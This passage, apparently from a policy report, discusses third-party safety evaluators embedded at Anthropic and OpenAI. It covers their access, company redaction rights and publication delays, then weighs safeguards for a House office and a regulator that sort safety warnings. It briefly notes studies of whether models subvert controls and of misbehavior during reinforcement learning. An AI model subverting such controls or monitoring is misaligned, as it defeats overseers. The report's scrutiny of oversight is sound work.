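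Those redactions can be extensive. On November 5, three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the redactions that affected them.

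The same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that an evaluator with deep access can publish an unwelcome finding, although readers have to take part of the reasoning on trust.

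Redaction had mattered less in an exercise that METR ran earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. Deeper access may give a company more to redact.

OpenAI has divided the work among four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

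| Evaluator | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert controls | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, studying OpenAI's alignment tests | One report, on released models only; OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions |
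| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI issued in September also allow time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if a dangerous model were due for release in a month, a two-month delay would make a warning about it useless to the public.

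If the engineer with the test logs worked at OpenAI, talking privately to one of these evaluators would be difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

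Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

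One of Transluce's terms is worth copying. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings in full. A warning about such a model would therefore reach people who can act on it, even if the public never saw it.

This kind of evaluation is expensive, since Apollo's six people will spend the equivalent of two years' work on one company. These evaluations also wouldn't replace public inboxes, because an evaluator at an AI company is unlikely to discover that a program in a hospital pharmacy drops decimal points.

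### Choices for a small office and a regulator

A House member's office needs different safeguards from a regulator that, like the SEC, receives about 1,000 tips a week, mainly because the House office can read all its individually written mail.

| Safeguard | House office | Regulator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and log discarded messages | Yes | Yes, for two years | In use; warnings recovered not measured |
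| Sample discarded and filed mail | Weekly look at the spam folder | Quarterly audit | Tested in lawsuits, not on office mail |
| Plant test warnings | One a month | 100 a year | Tested in airport security; proposed for mail |
| Receipts and feedback deadlines | For specific safety claims | Yes | In use in the EU; effect not measured |
| Verified identity | No | Optional | In use elsewhere; proposed for warnings |
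| Fees | No | No | Used against surges; warnings deterred not measured |
| Rate limits | No | Yes, with exemptions | Used against surges; warnings deterred not measured |
| Always send certain claims to a person | Yes | Yes, with fixed hours | Proposed |
| Second model | No | For warnings about the first model's maker | Tested on other tasks |
| List of isolated claims | Yes | Yes | Tested on lawsuits and debates, not mail |
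| Bridging | Only in a pilot | No | Used in consultations; proposed for Congress |
| Evaluators inside companies | Not applicable | Ask for unredacted reports | In use since autumn 2026; access to reports proposed |

The House office should start by not letting AI discard anything except spam. Software can group the form letters, which leaves staff about 14 hours of reading a week. The office mostly needs to make sure a warning gets past the junior employee who opens it, so the list of isolated claims should go to the legislative director every week with the original messages attached. Planting one warning a month is a weak test, since even if all 12 arrived in a year, the true share of warnings that get through could be as low as 78%. But each one takes 15 minutes to write, and a single failure would show the office where to look.

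The regulator can afford to have a person look at every tip, so it should use a model to set the order in which staff read tips and let only people close them. Anonymous senders should have a secure inbox like the EU AI Office's, where staff can ask the contractor which safety figures looked wrong. Giving feedback on every tip would take four people, so the regulator could start with feedback on the claims that always go to a person. If it can't pay for everything at once, it should begin with the log and the planted tests, which together take little more than a week of one person's time a year. It could then use the results to decide whether to spend the money on a better filter or on more people to read what the filter passes.
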